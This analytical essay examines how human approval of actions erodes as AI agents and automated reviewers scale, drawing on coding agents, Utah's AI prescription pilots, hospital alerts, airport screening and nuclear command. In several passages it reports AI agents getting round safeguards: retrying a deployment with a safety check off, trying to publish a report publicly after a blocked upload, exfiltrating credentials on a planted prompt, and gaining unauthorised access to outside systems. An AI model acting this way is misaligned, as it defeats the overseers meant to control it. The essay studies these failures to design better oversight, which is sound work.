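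The effect of a reviewer was clearer in OpenAI's Codex. With full access and no reviewer, 19 percent of the attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded. With OpenAI's Auto-review, 5.8 percent did, a reduction of roughly two thirds. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for the comparison, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

Automated approval is spreading beyond these two companies. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) cites an auto mode in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Comparable user approval rates for other vendors' agents are hard to find, so the 93 and 97 percent figures may be typical of coding agents or peculiar to one product.

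Willison's 11 percent matters more as agents take more actions. In the August experiment, people missed 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands, nearly eight times the automated reviewer's 11 percent. If those rates held in real use and the same share of agents' actions were dangerous, then once agents were taking more than about eight times as many actions as before, auto mode would let through more dangerous commands in total than people had. Between October 2025 and January 2026, before auto mode existed, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping had already grown from under 25 minutes to over 45.

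## What does the pattern predict for AI agents?

Take a company that runs 50 agents, each making 20 requests an hour. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how an arrangement that works can stop working as agents multiply. The amount of reviewing the company needs is

reviewer-hours per hour = agents × requests per agent × share sent to people × minutes per review ÷ 60

| Agents | Share sent to people | Time per review | Reviewer-hours needed every hour |
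|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 30 seconds | 8.3 |
| 50 | 2% | 5 minutes | 1.7 |
| 250 | 2% | 5 minutes | 8.3 |
| 250 | 0.4% | 5 minutes | 1.7 |
| 250 | 2% | 1 minute | 1.7 |

If people spend 30 seconds checking each request, the company needs at least nine full-time reviewers. If an automated reviewer handles 98 percent of requests, two people can spend five minutes on each of the rest. But once the company has five times as many agents, it needs nine people again. It can avoid hiring by sending the two reviewers only 0.4 percent of requests or by cutting each review to one minute, but both options reduce scrutiny.

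The filter also has to send few enough requests to people to reduce their workload. If it does, fivefold growth in requests doesn't require fivefold growth in staff. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who built a filter that approved about 90 percent of his agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. If a filter sent 10 percent of the 50 agents' requests to people for five minutes each, the load would be 8.3 reviewer-hours, the same as for the 30-second checks. The engineer now uses auto mode, usually with three or four sessions open at once, and one of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

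### Five predictions

If AI agents follow the same pattern as armies and offices, five things should happen over the next few years, though any of these predictions could be wrong.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permissions spread from harmless actions to consequential ones | The same users increasingly let agents delete data, pay or send messages without asking | Users widen permissions only for harmless actions |
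| Exempt categories grow | A rising share of equally risky actions skips approval | Organisations narrow exemptions as often as they widen them |
| Rules still require a person, but reviews get shorter | Median review time falls while the rule stays the same | Review time holds steady as volume grows |
| Cautious sectors follow early adopters | Health care and payments drop prior approval a few years after coding | They still require it in 2030, although capable agents are on sale |
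| Tightening follows visible incidents and then fades | New checks lapse within two years | The checks survive two years without another incident |

Each test has to compare actions of the same kind and risk, because people are using agents more for everything.

### From harmless actions to consequential ones

Agents are getting more important work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent, and the estimated market value of the average task rose by 27 percent. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites data from Britain's AI Security Institute in which tools that take actions grew from 27 to 65 percent of agents' tool use.

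None of these figures shows whether a person approved the actions. To test the prediction, a vendor would have to match each user's standing permissions with what the agent did under them, and follow the same users for a couple of years.

Some heavy users still approve consequential actions themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode when an agent is working on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a health technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Vorwerck was writing to promote auto mode, so these customers aren't a fair sample, but their choices are evidence against the simplest version of the prediction. Asking them again in two years would help show whether they kept these limits.

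In payments, a standing permission can become more powerful without anyone changing it. British banks must normally authenticate customers who make electronic payments, such as by PIN or face scan. Customers can exempt merchants they trust, and Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that this exemption might also cover purchases by an agent. A customer's exemption for a supermarket's website would then become much broader if an agent, rather than the customer, decided what to buy.

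### Do exemptions grow?

Contactless cards show how rules can widen an exemption before it widens in practice. Contactless payments of up to £100 are exempt from authentication, according to the law firm Linklaters. Since March 19, 2026, British banks and payment providers with strong fraud controls have been able to set their own limits, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm. But UK Finance, the industry's trade body, told customers that most people would see no immediate change. If most banks still have a £100 limit in 2028, inflation will have narrowed the exemption even though the regulator allowed higher limits.

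Utah provides a closer test, because the exemption there is for an AI system. In a pilot that began in late 2025, the state let the start-up Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor had originally written. The AI could handle 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, but no controlled substances. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's founders said they hoped to add drugs once the system had proved safe. So far the state has instead removed two drugs, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

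Across the state's whole programme, though, the exempt category has grown from renewals to new prescriptions within a year. In the autumn of 2026 Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). This is a more advanced task than renewing prescriptions, but the stakes may well be lower. Nolla's system can choose only from approved skin treatments, for adults without severe acne, and a poorly chosen acne cream is probably less dangerous than a wrongly renewed psychiatric drug.

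### A doctor's name on every prescription

Utah planned from the start to reduce review in stages. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three:

| Stage | Doctronic patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
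| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

At every stage, each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, who may have approved it personally or only set the protocol that the AI followed. By the third stage, at least nine in ten renewals will carry the name of a doctor who never looked at them. This resembles the third prediction, but Utah published the arrangement in advance, so it is a formal delegation, even though a doctor's name stays on the prescription.

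The prediction is about the reviews that doctors still do, and the state isn't collecting the figure that would test it. Doctronic's monthly reports have to include the number of renewals approved, denied and reviewed, and how often doctors agreed with the AI, but not how long each review took. A doctor who read each file for five minutes and one who clicked "agree" after five seconds could have the same agreement rate.

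That rate is already hard to interpret. In the first five months, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time. Since nobody rechecked the renewals the first doctor had accepted, the second review could only raise the rate.

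The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases. Doctors called 31 percent of those decisions overly cautious, or about 9 percent of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may be the right response, but excessive caution, like the finance director's delays, is easier to notice than the harm from approving the wrong request.

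Even so, supervision loosened more slowly than the plan allowed. After seven months, doctors were still reviewing every renewal in advance. The state had raised the requirement for leaving the first stage from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medications. If there were 20 groups, doctors would have to review 5,000 renewals before the last group could advance. The Utah Office of AI Policy says pilots leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and its record with Doctronic is consistent with that so far.

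### Are cautious sectors following?

Banks and doctors are starting to use agents for work that affects customers directly. In December 2025, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing customer trials after using agents mainly in the back office (Reuters, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). In October 2026, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide medications or care plans without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona.

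The order fits the prediction, but it would also fit if agents had become good enough for coding first and for other work later. Companies' responses to competitors would be better evidence of drift. If banks dropped customer approval soon after a rival did, without new evidence that their own agents were reliable, that would suggest competitive pressure. A bank that waited for its own trial results before dropping approval would be acting as a careful adopter should.

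### Tightening after incidents

In March 2026 the Financial Times obtained an internal Amazon email about poor availability of the company's website. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" linked partly to AI-assisted code changes, and that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

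If the reports are right, Amazon clearly moved approval up after visible failures. The headline of Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* gives the measures a 90-day term, so they may have been temporary from the start. No public account describes what happened after the 90 days. Amazon could test the prediction by publishing the share of AI-assisted changes that a senior engineer approved in February, in April and a year later.

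Utah's tightening doesn't fit as well. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In April the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, asked for its immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot running, set up a working group with the board and later announced the stricter conditions. Doctors' objections are a more likely cause than an accident, and an organised profession can keep objecting for much longer than the public remembers an outage.

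### Where the comparison with armies and firms fails

Much of the drift in armies and offices happens because people get tired or run out of time. An automated reviewer checks its thousandth request as thoroughly as its first, and a company can run more copies when volume rises. The prediction that review time will shrink therefore applies only to requests that people still review.

But copies of an AI reviewer tend to make the same errors. Suppose a forged invoice fools one human approver in ten. A fraudster who sends it to 100 companies will collect about ten payments. If all 100 companies use the same AI reviewer, and one forgery in ten fools it, the average is still ten payments, but each forgery yields either 100 payments or none. The fraudster can also test forgeries privately on the same model until one works, which raises the average. However, the supplier can correct a known error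 in every copy at once, whereas an army has to retrain its colonels one by one.

An automated reviewer also has nothing to lose. Fear of blame made some officers in Afghanistan stricter than their orders required, and nothing comparable restrains a model unless its developers train it to be cautious. Liability has to fall on a person or a company instead, and in payments it isn't yet clear which. The British government's July 2026 consultation asks whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for payments by agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*

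Aghion and Tirole's argument for overloading the boss is also weaker here, because an AI agent has no obvious reason to work harder when its supervisor is busy.

Finally, software can record every decision. Doctronic must log each decision point in its system and keep the records available for review. If companies released such logs, researchers could test most of the five predictions within a year or two.

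### Should a person have to approve every action?

In a passage quoted by Resilient Cyber, Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". On this view, oversight depends on whether people can watch the work and intervene effectively, and an agent should get more freedom as it proves reliable. Utah's stages apply the same idea to medicine. Doctronic adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, its AI, which asks about side effects and checks for drug interactions every time, may be replacing an approval that was already a formality.

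Physicians' groups have replied that approval is for more than catching errors. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also requires "judgment, context, and accountability". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep getting refills without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A refill can follow every rule in the protocol and still be a missed chance to notice that the patient needs something else.

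Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board's call for suspension. It wants every prescription decision to remain attributable to a clinician who meaningfully reviews the patient's circumstances. It also worries that busy doctors will rubber-stamp the AI's recommendations, so it asks for records of when they override them.

Both sides therefore agree that nominal approval is worth little. Anthropic would replace most of it with monitoring, while Public Citizen would require the doctor to actually review each case. If a state's doctors renewed a million prescriptions a year, reviewing each for three minutes would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 doctors working full time. Utah's doctors would have to take those hours from other patients, because nearly every county there is short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

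Utah's compromise, a named physician who doesn't see most of the cases, only partly meets the demand for accountability. A physician whose licence is at stake has good reason to insist on a short drug list and strict rules for passing cases to a person. But she can't exercise judgement about a patient she has never heard of, and if she is responsible for 10,000 renewals, a patient learns little from her name on one of them except whom to sue.

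The case for earned autonomy depends on how much evidence a trial can produce. If one renewal in 1,000 would cause serious harm, a trial of 250 renewals has a 78 percent chance of containing no such case. With 5,000 renewals the chance falls below 1 percent, so Utah's stricter threshold could expose the problem, provided the reviewing doctors recognise the harmful renewals. Rarer disasters soon require impractically large trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that a payment agent makes a ruinous transfer no more than once in 100,000, a bank would need about 300,000 transfers in a row without one.

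Requiring a named person to approve only the gravest actions also takes much less time than requiring one for everything. Suppose one request in 10,000 at the company with 50 agents could do irreversible harm. Such a request would come up every ten hours, so spending half an hour on each would average three minutes of work an hour. With 250 agents, the average would be 15 minutes. The workload stays low only if the company can recognise those requests before they run and resists adding less serious ones to the list.

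## How can the number of decisions be kept within what people can review?

A company that wants people to approve only the most serious actions needs a way to identify them. Hospitals have tried this with drug orders. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks it against the patient's other drugs and displays an alert if the combination is risky. Doctors override most of these alerts, often for good reason, because many combinations are safe if someone monitors the patient.

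### Sorting by severity

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. One displayed all alerts the same way. The other sorted them into tiers by severity and used a hard stop for the most severe, which prevented doctors from ordering the two drugs together. The table shows how often doctors complied.

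| | Untiered hospital | Tiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts over one year | 39,474 | 31,876 |
| Compliance, all alerts | 10% | 29% |
| Compliance, most severe | 34% | 100% |
| Compliance, moderately severe | 10% | 29% |

The 100 percent compliance rate doesn't show that doctors were paying attention, because the software left them no choice. Compliance with the moderate alerts is more informative, because doctors at the tiered hospital could still override them, and it was almost three times as high there. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide presenting the result, suggests that these doctors had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them.

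A later study tested that explanation at a Boston hospital that lost its tiered alerts in 2015, when it replaced its own records system with a commercial one. The old system had blocked the most dangerous combinations, required a reason to override a medium alert, and shown the mildest alerts as a line of text. In the new system, every alert interrupted the doctor, none blocked an order, and a single click could dismiss a whole batch. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, found that acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100 percent to 8.4 percent, and of medium alerts from 29.3 percent to 7.5 percent.

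The new system also flagged many more trivial combinations, but acceptance fell for identical pairs of drugs too. Nine months after the switch, the hospital hid the mildest alerts. This halved interruptions, but acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1 to 12.7 percent. Doctors may have stopped trusting the alerts by then. Still, the result suggests that a shorter queue isn't enough, and that serious requests also have to look and behave differently from routine ones. Wright and colleagues think the loss of strong tiers mattered most. They suspect that timing also contributed, because the new alerts appeared only when the doctor signed the order, after most of the work was done.

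Neither study measured harm to patients, and complying with an alert can be the wrong decision. In a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, an alert that was nearly a hard stop raised the share of desired responses from 13.5 to 57.2 percent for one risky combination of a blood thinner and an antibiotic. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed, though none came to harm, according to Penn Medicine.

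People also tend to overuse high-severity labels. Industrial plants aim to give about 5 percent of alarms high priority, but Hills, in a university thesis on plant alarms, found an average of five to six times the standard limit. Whoever adds an alarm presumably thinks it is important. If the most serious category at the company with 50 agents grew from one request in 10,000 to one in 200, spending half an hour on each review would take 2.5 hours of work every hour instead of three minutes.

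### Limiting the rate

In a refinery or chemical plant, one fault can set off dozens of alarms, and an operator who gets too many will miss some. Two documents guide how the industry manages this. One is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), an engineering users' association guide known as Publication 191, and the other is the American standard ISA-18.2. Emerson, which makes control systems, lists typical targets for each operator:

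| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | Over 10 |
| Share of ten-minute periods with more than 10 | Under 1% | Over 5% |

IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These are working targets, so they don't prove that operators become unsafe at the thirteenth alarm in an hour. They also can't be applied directly to approvals, because twelve an hour means one every five minutes, and at that rate the finance director's backlog already grows without limit.

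The more useful idea is that the target applies to the plant rather than the operator. IChemE defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act, so engineers can remove any alarm that doesn't require action. Emerson's list also includes a target for the ten most frequent alarms, which should make up no more than about 5 percent of the total. A company could similarly use its agents' logs to find the few harmless commands that cause most of the approval prompts.

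Software can usually pause an AI agent until a reviewer is free, whereas a tank in a chemical plant keeps filling while the operator is busy. Evidence on how well this works for AI agents is hard to find, but reviewers' time limits how many agents a company can keep busy. Two reviewers who spend five minutes on each request can answer 24 an hour. If each agent needs approval once every 2.5 hours of work, the reviewers can keep 60 agents busy. If the company runs 250, each agent will work for 2.5 hours and then wait nearly eight for an answer, so the company will pay for 250 agents and get the output of 60.

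This at least makes the choice explicit, since a manager can see that the company needs more reviewers or fewer agents. But 190 idle agents are a conspicuous expense, and exempting a few kinds of action from review would put them back to work the same day. Limits per team have a similar weakness, because a team allowed ten requests a day will learn to combine several actions in each request.

Agents may also try to get around a slow approval. Anthropic describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated reviewer stopped it. An agent that treats a slow approval as a failed step could do something similar, so it has to be told to wait.

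### Containment and undo

Many actions need approval only because of what they could damage. If an agent can't reach anything valuable, or if somebody can easily reverse what it does, there is less reason to ask first. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox for Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84 percent. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in its project, but it has no network access by default. The same reduction at the company with 50 agents would cut 1,000 requests an hour to 160.

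Containment also works when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that looked like ordinary setup work but told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. A reviewer who checks actions against the user's instructions would have found nothing wrong, since the user had supplied the instruction. Blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the transfer.

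A boundary can fail by allowing more than its designers realised. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry somebody else's key. The sandbox had also prevented customers' own security software from seeing what the agent was doing. In four more serious incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems after cybersecurity evaluations in which the models could reach the internet.

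Staging lets the agent finish its work on a copy, so that a person reviews the result once before it takes effect. According to Anthropic, agents at Adobe build pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers receive the finished changes for review. One review replaces hundreds of small ones, but reviewers may be tempted to approve a very large change without reading it properly, as happened with the foreclosure papers.

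Being able to undo an action can keep the review queue from causing delays, even when the number of reviews stays the same. Suppose the manufacturer's bank holds each payment for two days, during which the finance director can cancel it. At 11 requests an hour, she takes an average of an hour to answer, but payments no longer have to wait for her answer. But if requests arrive faster than she can review them, some holds will eventually expire before anyone has looked at the payments.

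People can also undo less than they tend to assume. Programmers can restore any version of their code that they saved, but a common reset command discards whatever they hadn't saved. Auto mode's reviewer now receives information on whether there is unsaved work before it evaluates such a command. Cowork has a sensible setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them, although overwriting a file can be just as destructive. If a web page shows the wrong price and customers buy at that price, restoring the page doesn't recover the money.

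### Approving the plan

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. People seem to take that decision more seriously, since Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans. A plan also shows how the steps fit together. Copying a customer list and opening a connection to an outside server may each look routine, but a reviewer who sees both in one plan can ask why it includes them.

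The approval is only as good as the agent's adherence to the plan. If each of 40 steps has a 1 percent chance of going beyond what the person approved, the chance that at least one does so is 33 percent. That rate is invented, and real ones are hard to find, but Anthropic's examples from its incident log show how departures happen:

- A user asked Claude to clean up old branches, meaning parallel versions of the code. Claude prepared to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local copies.
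- A user said "cancel my job". Claude chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.
- A deployment failed a safety check, so Claude tried again with the check switched off.

A more precise plan would have dealt with the first two, but no plan covers every obstacle. Software therefore has to compare each step with the plan and send it back to the person if it has a new target or switches off a safeguard. Companies already handle project budgets this way. After the board approves a $2 million factory extension, bills that match the budget go through, but a bill for something else needs its own approval.

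That comparison is difficult. Anthropic tells its automated reviewer to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, yet most of the reviewer's known mistakes came from taking something the user had said as permitting more than it did. The company tried rewording the instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

Delegation between agents makes this harder still. When one agent hands part of a job to another, the second agent's reviewer sees the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a step that nobody approved looks authorised. Anthropic checks the instruction at the handover, when it is still clear that it came from the first agent.

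### Automated review first

Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and edits to the project's own files without a model examining them, and sends most other actions to the automated reviewer. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer's quick filter flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and a slower second step cut that to 0.4 percent. At 1,000 harmless requests an hour, the second step would reduce false alarms from 85 to four.

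But the cases that reach people aren't necessarily the most serious ones. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way, and Claude Code brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user therefore sees the sessions where the agent got stuck. A dangerous action may never reach a person, which is fine if the reviewer blocks it but a problem if the reviewer approves it.

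A company that wants people to decide the most serious cases would have to sort actions by severity before they run. Anthropic already grades flagged sessions afterwards, from 0 for a harmless and reversible action to 10 for irreversible harm to the whole company. Deleting rows from a live database gets a 7. Grading beforehand is harder because the danger may depend on details not visible in the action itself, such as whether a backup exists.

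With such a filter, the protection is

share of grave actions stopped = share the filter labels as grave × share of those that people refuse

If the filter flags 83 percent of the actions that should be stopped and reviewers refuse 60 percent of those, about half are stopped. More careful reviewers could raise that to 83 percent but no further, because the other 17 percent never reach them. The filter should therefore send reviewers too many actions rather than too few, up to the limit of what they can review.

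Finding mislabelled actions by random sampling takes a lot of work. If one in 1,000 of the actions labelled safe is actually grave, a random sample of 300 has only a 26 percent chance of containing one. Testing with deliberate attacks is more efficient. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve its reviewer. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed. It also missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught, so a company needs to repeat the old tests after every fix.

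### Planting false threats

Airports use threat image projection to check whether screeners are still paying attention. The system adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Screeners in the European Union whose scores fall too low have to retrain before returning to screening.

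Planted requests are supposed to help by making threats less rare. In simulated video surveillance, people missed threats about 45 percent of the time when two appeared in two hours, but only 25 percent of the time when 25 appeared, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*. *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a study of airport screeners, found that changing how often threats appeared changed how readily screeners called something a threat. Part of the gain may therefore come from approvers refusing more requests overall, including good ones. The same study found no drop in performance over an hour, with or without breaks, so the rarity of threats may matter more than tiredness, at least over short periods.

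The method has better support as a measure of how well screeners detect threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 planted threats per screener, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. That held only if the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them.

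If a score can send someone to retraining, experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. A standard formula gives the effect of a longer test:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the old reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 takes about 170 planted threats, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390.

Those numbers are a problem for reviewers who see few grave requests. A reviewer who handles ten requests an hour, 3 percent of them planted, would see 100 planted ones in about two months. One who gets a grave request every ten hours would need more than 16 years. The company could cut this to about six months by planting as many false requests as there are real ones, or it could combine several reviewers' scores instead of measuring each reviewer separately.

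The fakes also have to be convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and the screeners found 34 percent of them unrealistic. Some showed a threat that seemed to pass through another object, or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners found 65 percent of images projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of those projected into bags. Screeners at the airport studied caught 88 percent of planted threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that such scores probably overstate how many real threats they would catch. Planted commands would be similarly easy to spot if they didn't fit the session, such as a command to delete a database in a session about choosing fonts.

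Somebody also has to use the results. GAO (2016) found that American airports hadn't been sending complete scores to the national database, partly because of incompatible software, and that this limited the use of the scores in training. The agency responsible has since fixed the problem.

For AI agents, the software would have to keep planted commands from running, as Anthropic's software did in its August experiment. Planted requests can also test whatever is exempt from human review. The manufacturer could send a fake routine bill through its emergency route, or a fake serious request through its automated filter, and see whether anyone notices. Without such tests, the other designs offer little protection against reclassification.

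| Design | Form of drift it mainly addresses | How drift can return |
|---|---|---|
| Severity tiers | Nominal approval of grave requests | Inflated labels crowd the top tier, or grave requests get a lower label |
| Rate limits, with agents that wait | Nominal approval under time pressure | The company exempts actions to get idle agents working |
| Containment and undo | Formal delegation through broad standing permissions | An action counts as contained or reversible when it isn't |
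| Plan approval | Nominal approval of long series of steps | A step counts as part of a plan that didn't include it |
| Automated first review | Nominal approval of routine requests | Automated approval of a grave action labelled safe |
| Planted requests | Nominal approval, plus reclassification and automated approval if the tests cover exempt actions | Reviewers learn to recognise the tests |

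## What stops an organisation from lowering the level anyway?

A company that caps its agents' approval requests can lift the cap as soon as the queue becomes a nuisance. A rule lasts only if it is hard to loosen when people most want to loosen it. Governments have worked especially hard on this with nuclear weapons, where a wrong approval could kill millions and a late one could leave nobody able to respond to an attack.

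### Permission in advance

Harry Truman made nuclear use the President's decision, and it remains so, according to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020). His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, began to share that authority with military commanders in the mid-1950s, starting with weapons for the air defence of American territory. In May 1957 he approved guidelines for wider use in emergencies, and detailed instructions to top commanders followed in late 1959. Burr (2001) published most of the text of those instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

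The argument for these instructions was speed. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, or less if launched from a submarine. If the attack killed the President or cut his communications, commanders who had to wait for his order could lose their weapons before it came. The number of requests didn't matter, because even one could arrive with too little time to reach the approver.

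Eisenhower tried to keep the permission narrow. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, a 1956 policy paper listed in the online archive The President and the Bomb, allowed only the President to authorise nuclear use in advance. At a June 1958 meeting, Eisenhower objected that giving the power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a rapid response might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

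The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and major attacks on large American forces abroad. They applied only until a commander could reach the President or his successor. The 1957 draft *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, also limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the President. Part of the retaliation could also be reversed, since the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

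But the commander himself had to judge whether an assault was "major" and whether the President was out of reach. Apart from a reference to missiles, the instructions didn't distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking anyone. As with self-defence strikes in Syria, the person who wanted to act also decided whether the exemption applied.

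Secrecy kept the instructions from officers who might have misused them, but also from critics who might have noticed the gap. The public first learned of them in the early 1980s. The Pentagon took nearly two more decades to agree to release details, and Burr's copy still has passages missing.

### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. On June 6, 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records that he chose one of several options from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and that the option needed extra money from Congress.

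The lock prevents anyone who has the weapon from setting it off without the code, including an allied army that seized a warhead or an American captain who panicked. However, the lock can't check whether the person who enters the code has the President's permission. If headquarters gives a general the code in advance, the general, rather than the President, decides whether the weapon can be used.

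The locks didn't end advance authorisation. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), top commanders had this authorisation during the most dangerous phases of the confrontation with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when Kennedy ordered the locks.

A lock can also delay a launch that the President has ordered. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for its Minuteman missiles until it had studied whether they were feasible, according to The President and the Bomb's *Permissive link for Minuteman*. The missiles eventually got locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros and left it that way until 1977, so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code,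 but if Blair was right, the people the locks were meant to restrain knew how to open them.

### Two people

The two-person rule bars anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Both people must be authorised, and each must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both at once.

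The two-person rule stops a lone officer from launching nuclear weapons through malice, breakdown or a simple mistake. It does much less to prevent an error that both officers share. If the President orders a launch because of a false alarm, both officers will receive a properly coded order and judge it genuine. The rule also doesn't apply to the President's decision, since American law doesn't require anyone to agree with him before he orders a launch.

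Together, the lock and the two-person rule make it hard for people at lower levels to take authority that the President hasn't given them, but neither prevents him from delegating it.

### What a company could copy

The imaginary manufacturer could lock its largest payments by having the bank release them only with a code from the finance director's phone. A department head couldn't get around the lock by relabelling a bill as an emergency repair, because the bank would still require the code. But the company will need a spare code for when the finance director is on a plane, and the lock won't work if everyone knows where to find the spare. The spare is safer if using it is conspicuous, for instance if the bank notifies the board each time. If the finance director can answer within ten minutes 95 percent of the time, about 11 of the year's 220 large payments will have to wait longer or use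 the spare.

Requiring a second director's approval would raise that number to about 21 if each is unavailable 5 percent of the time. The benefit depends on whether the two directors judge requests independently. If each misses 10 percent of bad requests, two independent reviews miss only 1 percent. If the second director goes along with the first one's approval half the time, they miss 5.5 percent. Hiding the first director's decision until both have decided would help. The usual emergency exemption lets one director act when the other can't be found, which gives a hurried requester a reason not to search hard.

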